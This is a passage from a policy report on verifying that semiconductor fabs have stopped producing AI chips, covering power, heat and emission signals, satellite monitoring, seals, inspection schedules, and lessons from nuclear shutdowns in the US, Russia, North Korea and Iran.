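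Electricity use separates the five degrees of shutdown into only three groups. A fab that has stopped taking wafers but left its machines on uses 63 to 92 percent of its normal power, and the upper end of that range would be hard to distinguish from a slow month. With its machines off, it uses less than a fifth of normal, whether or not inspectors have also removed the optics. If the owner has removed the machines or converted the building, the load depends mainly on whether anyone still needs the cleanroom.

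A small restart would be harder to notice than a full one. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC used 13.32 megawatt-hours per square metre of silicon in 2015, according to Semiconductor Engineering. At that rate, a fab processing 50,000 wafers a month would need about 64 MW, close to the 60 MW assumed for the hypothetical fab. A line processing 1,000 wafers a month would need only 1.3 MW.

Small lines use more energy per wafer, however. *Analysis of Energy Consumption in Fabs* (Pillai, 2011) found, from 27 observations in ISMI's surveys, that energy per unit of production fell by about 26 percent with each doubling of output. If this relation held for a line one-fiftieth the size, the energy per wafer would be almost six times as high and the load would rise to about 7 MW. That estimate may be too high, because the larger fabs in the data also tended to have newer equipment, and Pillai could not separate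 the two effects. A secret line inside a closed fab might therefore add 1 to 7 MW.

### What outsiders could measure

The next table extends the comparison to other signals. The water figures assume that all the fab's heat leaves by evaporation. The exhaust, lorry and staff figures are rough assumptions for a large fab.

| Signal | Working | No wafers, machines on | Machines off | Sensor and resolution | How often |
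|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 100 MW | 63–92 MW | Up to 17 MW | Thermal satellite, 100 m | Every 8 days, if clear |
| Electricity | 100 MW | 63–92 MW | Up to 17 MW | Supply meter, within 1% | Constantly, with access |
| Water evaporated, gallons a day | 950,000 | 600,000–870,000 | Up to 160,000 | Optical satellite, 0.3–1 m, for vapour plumes | About daily, if clear |
| Wastewater | Steady flow containing fluoride | Some flow, little fluoride | Almost none | Samples from a river or sewer | Whenever someone can collect them |
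| Exhaust | 2 tonnes a year of carbon tetrafluoride | Traces | None | Air sampler within about 10 km | Constantly |
| Gas and chemical deliveries | 50 lorries a day | 10 | Fewer than 5 | Optical satellite, 0.3 m | About daily, if clear |
| Staff | 2,500 | 500 | 50–100 | Optical satellite, 0.3 m, or radar, 0.5 m, for parked cars | Daily or more often |

Electricity use would be the most precise signal, but outsiders cannot read a foreign fab's meter. Satellite images of a substation, like those in the Federation of American Scientists' data-centre study, indicate how much power a site could draw but not how much it is drawing. A sharp thermal image of the transformers might show a drop in load. A large transformer turns roughly half a percent of the power passing through it into heat, and most of that loss grows with the square of the current, so it runs noticeably cooler at half load. However,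 no one seems to have published a test of this on a fab. Monitoring electricity use therefore requires the host's cooperation, a spy or a leak from the power company.

A fab's water use rises with the amount of heat it removes by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a fab removing 100 MW of heat this way would evaporate 42 kilograms a second, or about 950,000 gallons a day. A working fab also needs ultrapure water to rinse wafers, which would normally raise its intake well above an idle fab's. But the intake may not match production closely, because companies such as Intel recycle a growing share of their rinse water.

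The chemicals in a fab's wastewater are better evidence of a shutdown than the water's volume. Etching and cleaning leave fluoride in the water. The fab has to remove it before discharge, and lorries carry away the resulting sludge. With no wafers on the line, this waste would nearly stop even if every machine stayed on.

Fans keep blowing in an idle fab, but the exhaust no longer carries much gas from etching. If a working fab releases two tonnes of carbon tetrafluoride a year after treatment, a standard dispersion formula gives an extra 630 parts per trillion one kilometre downwind and 18 parts per trillion at ten kilometres, assuming a wind of four metres a second and average mixing conditions. The global background is about 90 parts per trillion, so a good laboratory could detect the increase at either distance. Aluminium smelters and other fabs release the gas too, and better exhaust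 treatment would weaken the signal. The sampler would also have to be inside the country, perhaps at a consulate or on an agreed overflight. Even so, air samples may be the best outside evidence that a fab has stopped production but kept its machines warm, since neither its heat nor its power use would show this.

Deliveries of special gases and acids would fall sharply when production stopped. Nitrogen supply is a less useful indicator, because idle machines that are still switched on need nitrogen to keep out air and moisture, so the nitrogen plant next door would keep running. Optical satellites can count lorries and parked cars but cannot show what the lorries carry. A fab normally works all night, so a car park that empties every evening would be a good sign that production has stopped, though an owner could defeat that check by bringing workers in by bus.

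### How satellites monitored nuclear plants

In *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) addressed the very similar problem of whether commercial satellites could confirm that plants had stopped making plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. Several nuclear powers had announced that they had stopped, but no treaty yet let inspectors check.

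Plutonium reactors and gaseous-diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers with many compressors, both produce large amounts of waste heat. Most of those examined in one study released it through cooling towers or into lakes and rivers. In a wet cooling tower, air becomes saturated with water vapour, some of which condenses into droplets as the air cools. The plume remains visible until it has mixed with enough drier air. By the study's calculations, the plume from a reactor tower at Seversk in Siberia on a 20-degree Celsius day would stretch 50 to 500 metres at 80 percent humidity, depending on how stable the air was, and 20 to 200 metres at 50 percent.

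Thermal satellites detect infrared light with wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, about 20 times as long as visible light, so a telescope has to be about 20 times wider to produce an equally sharp thermal image. At the time, commercial satellites could take visible images with a resolution of one metre, but the thermal sensors on Landsat-5, Landsat-7 and ASTER had resolutions of 120, 60 and 90 metres. These sensors could distinguish temperature differences of 0.2 to 1 degree and returned to a site every 16 days. They also worked at night and against snow, where a white plume is hard to see.

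Zhang and von Hippel combined new commercial images with declassified pictures from American Corona spy satellites and thermal images that other researchers had analysed.

| Site | Plant | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seversk, Russia | Two reactors, 1,200 and 1,900 MW of heat | Corona, 1.8 m, 1971 | Vapour visible in the tower tops |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Diffusion plant, about 1,000 MW | Landsat-5, 1991 and 1994 | Plumes visible in 1991; roofs clearly hot in 1994 but fainter in 1991, perhaps because of wind |
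| Lanzhou, China | Diffusion plant, about 86 MW at full capacity | Landsat-5, 1989; IKONOS, 1 m, 2000 | No heat detected in 1989; no plumes in 2000, so judged idle |
| Khushab, Pakistan | Reactor, 40–70 MW | IKONOS, 2000 | Faint plumes over some vents, so judged to be running |
| Dimona, Israel | Reactor, about 70 MW | Corona, 1.8 m, 1971 | Dry desert air would make a shutdown hard to verify |
| Ozersk, Russia | Several reactors beside a lake | Landsat-5, 1987 and 1993 | Water up to 10 and 15 degrees warmer than the rest of the lake |
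| Chernobyl, Ukraine | Four power reactors with a cooling pond | Landsat-5, before and after the 1986 accident | A clear change in the temperature pattern |
| Almelo, Netherlands | Centrifuge plant | Landsat-5, 1992 | No convincing signal |

By one calculation, existing thermal satellites could not show whether Pakistan's small centrifuge plant at Kahuta was running. The plant's buildings would fill only 5 to 10 percent of a Landsat-5 pixel, and the plant could start and stop between two passes of the satellite.

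Most of the clear results show that a plant was running, which is easier than showing that it was not. Chernobyl provides the best comparison of a site before and after a shutdown, but four large power reactors are easy to detect. The blank thermal image of Lanzhou is a more relevant warning, because Zhang and von Hippel could not tell whether the plant was idle in 1989 or too faint for the sensor. The absence of plumes in 2000 is better evidence that the plant had stopped, but it was observed on a single morning.

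The study concludes that satellites could increase confidence in a declared halt and supplement inspections, but not replace them. Fabs are generally smaller and cooler than diffusion plants and reactors, so this conclusion casts doubt on the claim by Barnett and colleagues that rivals could confirm a production halt "with ease".

### Which nuclear plant a fab resembles

A 100 MW fab with a roof of 50,000 square metres would use 2 kilowatts per square metre, close to the 2.4 at the Lanzhou diffusion plant and the 2.6 at Portsmouth, but its roof would be much cooler. The process gas in a diffusion plant is usually hotter than 70 degrees, and the American plants blew the hot air out through roof vents. A fab keeps its cleanroom at about 22 degrees and removes most of the heat with chilled water. Its roof would therefore look more like that of the air-conditioned centrifuge plant at Almelo,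 where the satellite found nothing convincing.

The cooling towers would be the best place to look for signs of a shutdown. A fab's towers use fans, like those at the Lanzhou enrichment plant and the Khushab and Dimona reactors, and the two reactors produced slightly less heat than a large fab. A fab in humid Taiwan should often have visible plumes, but plumes in Arizona's dry air might be hard to see, as they are at Dimona.

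Thermal satellites might detect the towers even though each one is much smaller than a pixel. The sensor averages the temperature over the whole pixel, so Zhang and von Hippel use this condition:

plume area × extra temperature ≥ pixel area × smallest detectable temperature difference

One tower at Seversk removed 200 to 250 MW of heat. Its top covered about 700 square metres and released air about 14.5 degrees warmer than the surroundings, so the left side of the condition was roughly 10,000. Scaled in proportion to the heat, the value would be about 4,400 for a working 100 MW fab, 2,800 to 4,100 for one with idling machines, and at most 750 for one with its machines off. The thresholds were 7,000 to 14,000 for Landsat-5, 2,000 to 4,000 for Landsat-7 and 1,600 for ASTER.

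On these figures, ASTER could have distinguished a fab with its machines off from a working or idling one, but the working and idling fabs would have looked much the same. The real signal may be weaker, because fans push air out of a fab's towers faster, so the towers can have smaller openings for the same amount of heat.

### What newer satellites add

Two newer Landsat satellites, launched in 2013 and 2021, have thermal pixels of 100 metres and can resolve temperature differences of about 0.1 degrees. Their detection threshold is about 1,000 on the same scale, which is low enough to detect an idling fab but slightly too high to detect one with its machines off. Together they pass over each site every eight days.

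Sharper thermal images would help more than extra sensitivity. HotSat-1, which the British company SatVu launched in June 2023, had a resolution of 3.5 metres. A cooling-tower fan ten metres wide would cover about six of its pixels, so an analyst could count the fans releasing warm air. That might distinguish a fully loaded fab from one running at two-thirds of its normal power, unless the owner spread the load evenly across all the fans. The satellite failed after six months, which shows the risk of relying on a single operator.

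Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and the best commercial ones can show details smaller than half a metre. They could show that cars filled the car park at three in the morning, that a gas tank had disappeared or that crates were at a loading bay. They do not measure heat and cannot show a thin vapour plume, so they would not reveal whether machines were on.

A satellite does not need to watch a fab constantly, because a wafer spends at least ten weeks inside. The two Landsat satellites would pass over a site eight times in that period. If half of the passes were cloudy and an analyst had a 50 percent chance of noticing a restart in each clear image, the analyst would have about a 90 percent chance of catching it before the first chips came out. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which would not be true if the restarted line were too small to detect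 in any of the images.

Commercial images would also let smaller countries check the claims of larger ones. Zhang and von Hippel worried that a state might buy all the images of its own sensitive sites, but thought competition among satellite operators would prevent this. In October 2001, the US government bought exclusive rights to IKONOS images of Afghanistan. Today there are many more operators, though most need a government licence.

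### Idle fabs that look busy

An honest owner may keep a closed fab warm to protect its machines, or while staff remove toxic gases. Governments may also have reasons unrelated to chips for keeping a plant running. In 2000, Russia was still running three plutonium reactors because nearby towns depended on them for heat. If an agreement allows a fab to keep its machines on, a strong heat signal will not be evidence of cheating, so other states will learn little from watching for it.

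Neighbouring plants cause a similar problem. At Ozersk, the warm patch in the lake was larger in 1993 than in 1987, even though all five plutonium reactors had reportedly shut by the end of 1990. The heat presumably came from other reactors on the site, which made tritium. At Lanzhou, vapour rose from a coal-fired plant near the idle enrichment building, and a blurrier image might have merged the two. Fabs often stand in industrial parks and may share cooling plants, substations or a nitrogen supplier with their neighbours. If one of SMIC's two connected buildings closed and the other kept working, the heat from a shared cooling plant would not show which one was running.

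A shutdown is even harder to confirm from outside when a mixed fab stops only its AI chip production. An EUV machine is rated at about 1 MW, according to EE Power's *Protecting Critical Power Supplies With 24/7 Chip Production*, so switching off ten would cut the load of a 100 MW fab by up to a tenth. But energy savings can cause a similar drop without stopping any machines. TSMC has reduced the peak power of its EUV machines by 44 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reduces peak power consumption of EUV tools by 44 percent*, which would save up to 4.4 MW across ten machines. If the fab switched from AI processors to phone processors on the same machines, the load might not change at all.

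Even a large cut in output might be hard to detect. If the relation Pillai found across fabs also held within a single fab, halving output would cut the fab's power use by only about a third.

### Working fabs that look idle

A state could try to hide production by hiding the heat it gives off. Mixing outside air into a cooling tower can remove the visible plume, and Zhang and von Hippel estimate that lowering the humidity of the exhaust by about 10 percent would be enough. This would make the tower much less effective at cooling unless the outside air was very dry.

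A river could also carry the heat away. By their figures, a plant releasing 1,000 MW into water through a long pipe with many holes would need a flow of about 1,200 cubic metres a second to stay below ASTER's threshold. A 100 MW fab would need a tenth of that flow, which many rivers could supply.

Attempts to hide waste heat go back to the start of the Soviet nuclear programme. *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor* (Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues, 2016) quotes a letter in which the physicist Igor Kurchatov urged the government to build the plant at Ozersk beside a lake, because steam from cooling towers would reveal it. That was sensible before thermal satellites existed, but Landsat-5 later detected the warm water in the lake.

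Kim and colleagues also examine pumping groundwater through a small reactor and returning it underground. Only the tops of the wells might be visible. A reactor producing 30 MW of heat would need 8,900 cubic metres of water a day if it warmed the water by 70 degrees, which one large well could supply. With a rise of only 10 degrees, it would need 62,000.

A fab's cooling system runs at much lower temperatures than a reactor's, so the 10-degree case fits a fab better. In that case, a 100 MW fab would need about 207,000 cubic metres of groundwater a day, or more than 20 large wells. A restarted line drawing 7 MW would need only about 14,000 cubic metres, which two wells could provide. Groundwater cooling could therefore hide a small line, but probably not a whole fab.

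An owner could hide production most easily if the whole fab were allowed to idle. If its load already varied between 63 and 92 MW for legitimate reasons, the owner could run a small line without any effort to hide the heat. An agreement that relied on outside monitoring should therefore require owners to switch the machines off, even though a restart would then take longer.

### What agreed meters would settle

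Meters on a fab's supply cables would remove much of this uncertainty. The host would have to let inspectors install and seal them, but nobody would need to enter the cleanroom regularly. The meters could send readings to the other parties every hour, at night and in any weather.

The same meters would detect much smaller restarts if a fab's machines were off rather than idling. Suppose the daily load with the machines off varies randomly by about 1 MW. The 30-day average would vary by only about 0.2 MW, so a line adding 1.3 MW would stand out within a month. If the machines were idling and the daily load varied by 5 MW, the 30-day average would vary by 0.9 MW, and the same line could easily be missed. Inspectors would also have to correct for temperature and humidity, because weather affects the load for many days in a row and averaging would not remove its effect.

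If an agreement allowed a closed 100 MW fab to use 20 MW, and its cleanroom needed only 17 MW, the owner could run the small secret line within the limit. Inspectors should instead measure the load after the shutdown, use that as the baseline, and investigate any lasting increase. They should expect some changes to have innocent causes. Applied Materials' *Leading chipmakers aim to make new fabs more sustainable* describes a control system that saves 13.4 million kilowatt-hours a year at TSMC's Fab 15B, an average of 1.5 MW, which is slightly more than the smallest estimate for the secret line.

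In a mixed fab, inspectors would need separate meters for different groups of machines, which few fabs already have. *Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by Hopf, Ismail and colleagues, reports that sensors tracking the consumption of individual machines are rare and that companies often do not know how much of their energy use is fixed. Detailed readings could reveal how busy a line is or how long its steps take, so owners might agree only to daily totals. Even the most detailed readings would not show which chips a machine was making.

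A dishonest owner could avoid the meters by running machines from a generator or an undeclared cable. Inspectors could check for this by measuring the heat that leaves in the cooling water, since almost all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat. They would need to measure both the water's flow and how much it warms. SEMI (2025), the chip-equipment industry's trade association, points out that some equipment keeps its cooling water flowing at a high, steady rate and barely warms it, so an idle machine can look busy if inspectors measure only the flow. If the cables delivered 17 MW and the cooling system removed 22 MW, the inspectors would need to find the source of the extra 5 MW.

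With these checks, a steady low reading would be strong evidence that the machines in a closed fab were off. It would not show whether they were still in the fab and ready to restart or the owner had moved them to another building.

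## Confirming a shutdown on site and keeping it confirmed

Inspectors have to go inside a closed fab to learn whether its machines are still there and still off. No state seems to have closed a fab under inspection, so a procedure for fabs has to be based on nuclear sites, where inspectors have checked closed plants for decades. Zhang, a co-author of the satellite study, considered how to show that military reprocessing plants in Israel, India and Pakistan had shut down. He judged visits and environmental monitoring at the site to be the most effective measures.

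### From the last wafer to a sealed fab

Both sides would first have to agree which machines matter most. The IAEA has an "essential equipment list" for each type of nuclear plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, a study by independent nuclear experts. The agency keeps inspecting a closed plant until it has verified that the critical items on the list have been removed or destroyed. A list for fabs would probably start with the lithography machines and the coater-developers beside them.

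Before the inspectors arrived, the owner would declare every important machine, with its serial number and its place on the floor plan. The inspectors would walk through the building, check the machines against the declaration and the machine register, and photograph each one. They would also write down the exposure count of each lithography machine, which should be the same on the next visit if the machine has not been used. A missing machine would be the most serious discovery at this stage, because it might already be in another building.

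The unfinished wafers come next, because they would allow the quickest restart. In the hypothetical fab, they would fill 6,000 carriers. The owner could crush them, send them to storage in another country, or finish them under supervision and hand over any AI dies. Inspectors would not have to examine them all right away, because they could keep boxes of wafers under seal. When American inspectors checked Russian plutonium under a 1997 agreement, they confirmed only that a few randomly chosen containers held something radioactive. But every container had a tag and a seal, so a better measurement later would expose any deception.

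The owner would also hand over the masks, although this might not delay a restart by much. The layout files would still exist, and a mask shop could probably make a new set from them within a few months, while engineers were restarting the machines.

Once staff had flushed the gas pipes and switched off the machines, the inspectors would attach seals to the circuit breakers, the doors through which wafers enter each machine, and the valves on the supply lines. They would put cameras at the entrances and loading docks and meters on the power cables. The International Panel on Fissile Materials lists seven comparable measures for a closed reprocessing plant, including seals on the controls of the machine that chops up spent fuel, flow sensors clamped to the outside of pipes, and checks on a solvent the process needs. The panel thinks two or three of the seven would normally be enough.

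| Measure at a closed fab | What it could reveal | How an owner might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | Someone has powered, loaded or supplied a machine | Bypass the sealed point, or open the seal without leaving a trace |
| Cameras | People, crates or wafer carriers going in or out | Block the view, or use another entrance |
| Power meters | Machines are on | Use a generator or an undeclared cable |
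| Exposure counters | Someone has used a lithography machine | Alter the software |
| Visits | Machines are missing, or new ones have arrived | Finish the work between visits |

Each measure has a weakness that another partly covers. An owner who bypassed a sealed breaker would still draw power through the meter, and one who brought in a generator would have to get it past the cameras.

The cameras and electronic seals could send their data abroad, with a digital signature on each message so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. By 2008 the IAEA was moving towards cameras that transmitted images in real time, but not every country allowed this. If the signal from a fab is lost, inspectors should visit within a day or two. The agreement also has to allow for emergencies. If a gas pipe leaked, staff might need to cut a seal to reach a valve. They should then report the broken seal within hours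 and let an inspector replace it.

### How a tamper-evident seal works

A tamper-evident seal is a loop that nobody should be able to open and reclose without leaving a trace, though it does not keep anyone out.

For decades the IAEA's standard seal was a two-part metal cap about the size of a large coin. Before sending one out, technicians recorded the random marks on its inner surface. At the site, the inspector passed a wire through, for example, a valve handle and a fixed bracket, joined the ends inside the cap and snapped the halves together. On the next visit the inspector cut the wire, attached a new seal and took the old one back to headquarters, where technicians compared its marks with their records, which a forged cap would not match.

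Inspectors can check newer seals on site. In one type, the loop is a bundle of optical fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. The inspector can shine light through the rest, photograph the pattern it makes and compare it with the original. An electronic seal sends pulses of light around the loop and records the time of any interruption. Electronic seals would suit a fab best, because inspectors could learn of a break within hours.

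A genuine, intact seal is good evidence that the loop stayed closed between two dates. But the owner could still have used the machine by connecting a new cable behind the sealed breaker or unscrewing the bracket from the wall. A safeguards document by the reactor maker GE Vernova defines containment as the walls, containers and other structures that prevent undetected access, with seals or surveillance to assure that they stay intact. Inspectors therefore have to examine both the seal and whatever it is attached to.

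Seals can also fail outright. In the 1990s and 2000s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested hundreds of types, many of them cheap commercial ones, and found ways to defeat nearly all of them, often within minutes and with simple tools. A government with months to practise would do better, so inspectors should use more than one type and not announce which ones.

Some seals will break by accident. If each closed fab had 500 seals, and each seal had a 1 percent chance of breaking this way in a year, inspectors would have to explain about five broken seals per fab every year.

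### How often inspectors would have to return

Inspectors must discover a restart well before the fab has usable chips. In the worst case, the owner begins work as soon as they leave, so the gap between two checks must be shorter than the restart time. It must be shorter by enough for other states to confirm what has happened and do something about it:

longest safe interval = shortest restart time − time to confirm − time to respond

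The table applies this to two degrees of shutdown, using the shortest restart times estimated above. It assumes that no unfinished wafers remain and that confirmation takes a week.

| | No new wafers, machines on | Machines powered down |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest restart time | 10 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Longest interval if a response takes 4 weeks | 5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Longest interval if a response takes 13 weeks | None is short enough | 3 weeks |

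If other governments need three months to respond, no schedule of visits can make the mildest shutdown safe. Even if inspectors stayed in the cleanroom around the clock and reported the first wafer within an hour, the plant would produce chips before those governments responded.

Powering down the machines gives governments more time to respond, but not much. Some of the 17 weeks might be spent on work that inspectors at the fab couldn't see, such as rehiring engineers and ordering spare parts. If that took four weeks, only 13 weeks would remain after the first broken seal, and a three-month response would again come too late. Governments could fix this by preparing their response in advance or by removing key parts from the machines.

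The rule also works only if every check would reveal a restart. If a visit had only an 80 percent chance of revealing one, inspectors would need two visits within the period to reach 96 percent, which would halve the interval between visits. Electronic seals and meters would cut the interval between checks to a day or less, but inspectors would still have to visit to confirm that the instruments were genuine and that nobody had bypassed them. Some visits should be random and at short notice so that the owner cannot plan around them.

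The International Panel on Fissile Materials concluded that seals, disabled equipment and an inspection every one to three years would be enough for most closed nuclear plants. Fabs would need more frequent inspections. Even a fab that had lost all its important machines, and so would take at least a year to restart, would need a check about every 38 weeks if a response took three months.

### How many machines to check

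On each visit, inspectors could save time by checking a random sample of the sealed machines. If the owner has tampered with d machines out of N, and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N−d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no tampered machine.

Take a fab with 500 sealed machines, of which the owner has tampered with 10, and inspectors who check 100. The fraction works out as

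(400 × 399 × … × 391) ÷ (500 × 499 × … × 491) ≈ 0.105

so the chance of detection is about 90 percent. Each tampered machine has roughly a four in five chance of escaping the sample, and 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.107, close to the exact figure. A second visit with a fresh random sample would raise the chance to about 99 percent, provided that the owner left the same machines tampered with.

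A secret production line would probably be easier to catch than tampering with a single machine, because a line needs at least one of every kind of machine. If the owner had unsealed 40 of the 500 machines, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 92 percent of the time. If the owner had tampered with only one machine, perhaps to take out its optics for use elsewhere, a sample of 100 would include it only 20 percent of the time. Inspectors should therefore check every lithography machine on every visit and sample the rest.

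The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. If they noticed it only half the time, the 90 percent chance would fall to about 65 percent. If the owner had learned to open that type of seal without leaving a trace, inspectors would find nothing even if they checked all 500.

The inspections would take little labor. At ten minutes per seal, checking 100 seals would take about 17 hours. Two inspectors working together would need two days to check the seals, cameras and meters. Visiting every three weeks would take about 70 person-days a year.

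### The plutonium reactors that stayed closed

The United States and Russia have managed with far less. On 23 September 1997, Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an agreement that barred both countries from restarting 24 closed plutonium reactors, 14 American and 10 Russian. Three Russian reactors that still heated Siberian cities could keep running, but Russia was to modify them by the end of 2000 so that they no longer made weapons-grade plutonium, as Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign Agreements On Plutonium-Production Reactors* reported at the time.

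An earlier attempt had failed. The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Concerning the Shutdown of Plutonium Production Reactors*, signed in June 1994, required the reactors still running to close by 2000, but Russia would not let it take effect until the cities had another source of energy. It also left the checking procedures to be worked out later, whereas the 1997 agreement set them out in a detailed annex.

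Under the U.S.-Russia plutonium agreement, each side could visit each of the other's closed reactors once a year. Monitors could spend up to five days and 30 person-days at a reactor in the first year, then up to four days and 16 person-days a year at each site. They had the right to attach seals that would make it impossible to start a reactor undetected, but at first they chose only to inspect the control rooms, cooling pipes, pumps and fuel-discharge rooms and take photographs to compare with the next year's. Later they added seals at a few key points.

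According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, by 2008 the visits had gone as both sides expected and most of the closed reactors were unusable. The three reactors in Siberia kept running for years after the deadline. *Russian Plutonium-Producing Reactors Closed*, in Arms Control Today, reported that the two at Seversk shut down in April and June 2008. *Russian Weapons-Grade Plutonium Reactor Shut Down Ahead of Schedule* (2008), a statement from the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, credited the first of these closures to a joint US-Russian programme. The last reactor stopped in 2010.

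This is the best record of the three nuclear cases but also the easiest test, because both countries had more plutonium than they wanted and the closed reactors were old. The owner of a modern fab would have strong commercial reasons to reopen it.

### North Korea's freeze, 1994–2002

The freeze at Yongbyon began under the 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea and lasted eight years. It covered the same three plants as the later disablement, along with two unfinished reactors, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The IAEA used seals and cameras, and kept inspectors on the site continuously from November 1994.

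The freeze at Yongbyon collapsed because of events elsewhere. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a separate, secret programme to enrich uranium, which seals at Yongbyon could not have revealed. A month later the United States announced that it would end the fuel-oil deliveries it had promised in return for the freeze. In a letter that Atomic Archive reproduces, North Korea replied that the freeze had depended on the oil and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras.

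The rest took less than three weeks. On 12 December, North Korea gave notice that it would restart its plants. The IAEA (2002) reported that on 21 December North Korean workers cut most of the seals at the reactor and interfered with the cameras. The next day they removed the seals from the pond that held about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and on 23 and 24 December they moved on to the fuel and reprocessing plants. North Korea then ordered the inspectors out. They prepared to leave on 31 December and took the cut metal seals home.

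The monitoring had worked, since the agency knew which plants North Korea had unsealed and on which days.

### Iran after 2015

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, which took effect in January 2016, Iran put roughly 13,000 surplus centrifuges into storage at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. It also removed the core vessel from an unfinished reactor at Arak and filled the vessel with concrete. By 2018 the agency had about 2,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment in Iran, and its cameras there took hundreds of thousands of pictures a day.

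The Iran nuclear deal banned uranium enrichment at Fordow for 15 years but let Iran leave 1,044 centrifuges in place. In November 2019, after the United States had left the deal, Iran moved a cylinder of uranium gas into the plant and began enriching about three days later. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency saw this, and the agency told its members within days. Fordow had been in much the same condition as a fab that stops taking wafers but keeps its machines ready. Such a fab would take longer to resume production only because it needs ten weeks to turn out its first product.

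The monitoring then declined in stages. In February 2021 Iran began withholding the camera recordings and promised to release them only if the other side lifted sanctions. In June 2021 sabotage at a workshop for centrifuge parts in Karaj destroyed one of the agency's cameras, and Iran never produced that camera's recording. The agency could not install replacements until December. The removal of 27 cameras in June 2022 followed criticism of Iran by the IAEA's board. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that without the cameras the agency would lose its continuous record within three or four weeks.

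In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Iran suspended cooperation in early July, and the last inspectors left within days. Some returned to undamaged sites from late August, but at the start of 2026 Iran had still not let them into the three main sites attacked, and they could not confirm what had become of the uranium closest to weapons grade. Seals and cameras are unlikely to survive a bombing, so states that attacked a closed fab might also destroy the evidence that it was closed.

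### What happens when the host expels the inspectors

In both North Korea and Iran, inspectors noticed the first open violations almost immediately but could not stop them. On 6 January 2003, the IAEA's board deplored North Korea's actions "in the strongest terms", in a resolution that CBS News published. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the meeting that the country had shown "complete defiance" of its obligations, according to USINFO (2003), a US government news service. Four days later, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

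The date on which the seals are cut tells other states when a restart could have begun. If a host expelled inspectors from a powered-down fab, other states would know that its first chips were at least four months away, less any time the owner had saved by preparing in advance. If the fab had only stopped taking wafers, they would have 10 weeks, and they could waste much of that time arguing about whether the host meant to restart.

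The agreement should therefore specify in advance how members will interpret and respond to each event. A failed camera might lead to a visit within two days. If the host refused the visit or expelled the inspectors, the other members would treat the fab as restarting and begin the response they had already agreed on. Governments may be reluctant to bind themselves like this, because a broken data link during a crisis could then set off sanctions or worse. But if each member waits to see what happens at the fab next, they will use up the time gained by the shutdown.

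A notice period might help against a state that wants to leave legally. The 1994 agreement on plutonium reactors would have let either side withdraw on one year's notice, and the limits on plutonium already produced would have continued afterwards. A similar clause for fabs would give other members more time than a powered-down fab needs to restart, and would keep controls on chips in place after the agreement ended. It would not restrain a state that ignored the clause.

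If inspectors were expelled, other states could again monitor the plant only from outside. A restart would then be delayed only by missing parts that the inspectors had already moved to another country.

Inspectors who return years later might find it hard to resume where they left off. Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003), written soon after North Korea expelled inspectors from Yongbyon, warned that recreating the freeze of late 2002 might be difficult or impossible, depending on what the country had done in the meantime. At a fab, the old exposure counts would help inspectors work out how much the lithography machines had run in their absence, but not where the chips had gone.

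### Who would inspect

Rival states may not want to leave all the checking to an international agency. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would also check compliance themselves, alongside the technical body. The 1997 reactor agreement relied on the United States and Russia alone. On the American side, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) monitored the reactors with the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to NNSA's *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement*.

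A mixed team seems better for a closed fab. An international inspector would lead it and keep the records, and specialists from each side would be present when the team attached or checked a seal. Each side would then have its own evidence if the other broke the agreement.

The host should have only limited power to reject inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country. Iran had the right to refuse individual inspectors, but its decision removed people who knew the plants well. An agreement on fabs could let a host reject a few inspectors a year, as long as enough qualified ones remained.

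Very few people outside the industry could tell whether an EUV machine was complete. Engineers from ASML or Tokyo Electron could recognise an empty casing, find a missing light source, read a service log, or identify which part to remove to make a machine hardest to restart. They would also know how to switch it off without damaging it.

But the machine makers that employ these engineers earn money when fabs run, and might prefer a shutdown that is easy to reverse. China could also suspect a Dutch or Japanese engineer of working for Western intelligence, and the engineers might learn things that helped their company sell to a competitor. The inspectorate could reduce these risks by hiring engineers directly for several years and barring them from going straight back to sales or product development. Chinese engineers would have to do the same work on machines made in China, with foreign inspectors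 watching.

Former and remaining employees of the fab could also help verify the shutdown. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes would work for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production. A closed fab might have only 50 to 100 staff, few enough for inspectors to interview all of them. A restart would need many more people, and any one of them could report it.

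### What an idle fab still has to hide

Inspectors can learn fewer secrets from a closed fab than from a working one. With no wafers on the line, they cannot learn the fab's current yield or its customers' order volumes. The recipes remain in the computers, but the owner could copy them to a secure place and erase them from the machines before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors would still see the floor layout, the number of each kind of machine, and any modifications the owner's engineers had made.

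The owner could cover sensitive parts of a machine, as the managed-access rules for chemical plants allow. An inspector checking a seal on a breaker does not need to see inside the machine. Inspectors do need to see inside the lithography machines to confirm whether the optics are still there, but the owner could uncover one section at a time.

Cameras are a harder problem because the host would worry that they might record more than they should, and the inspectors would worry that the host had altered them. The inspectorate could bring several identical cameras and let the host choose some at random to take apart, while the others go on the wall. The cameras could also point only at doors and send a picture only when something moves.

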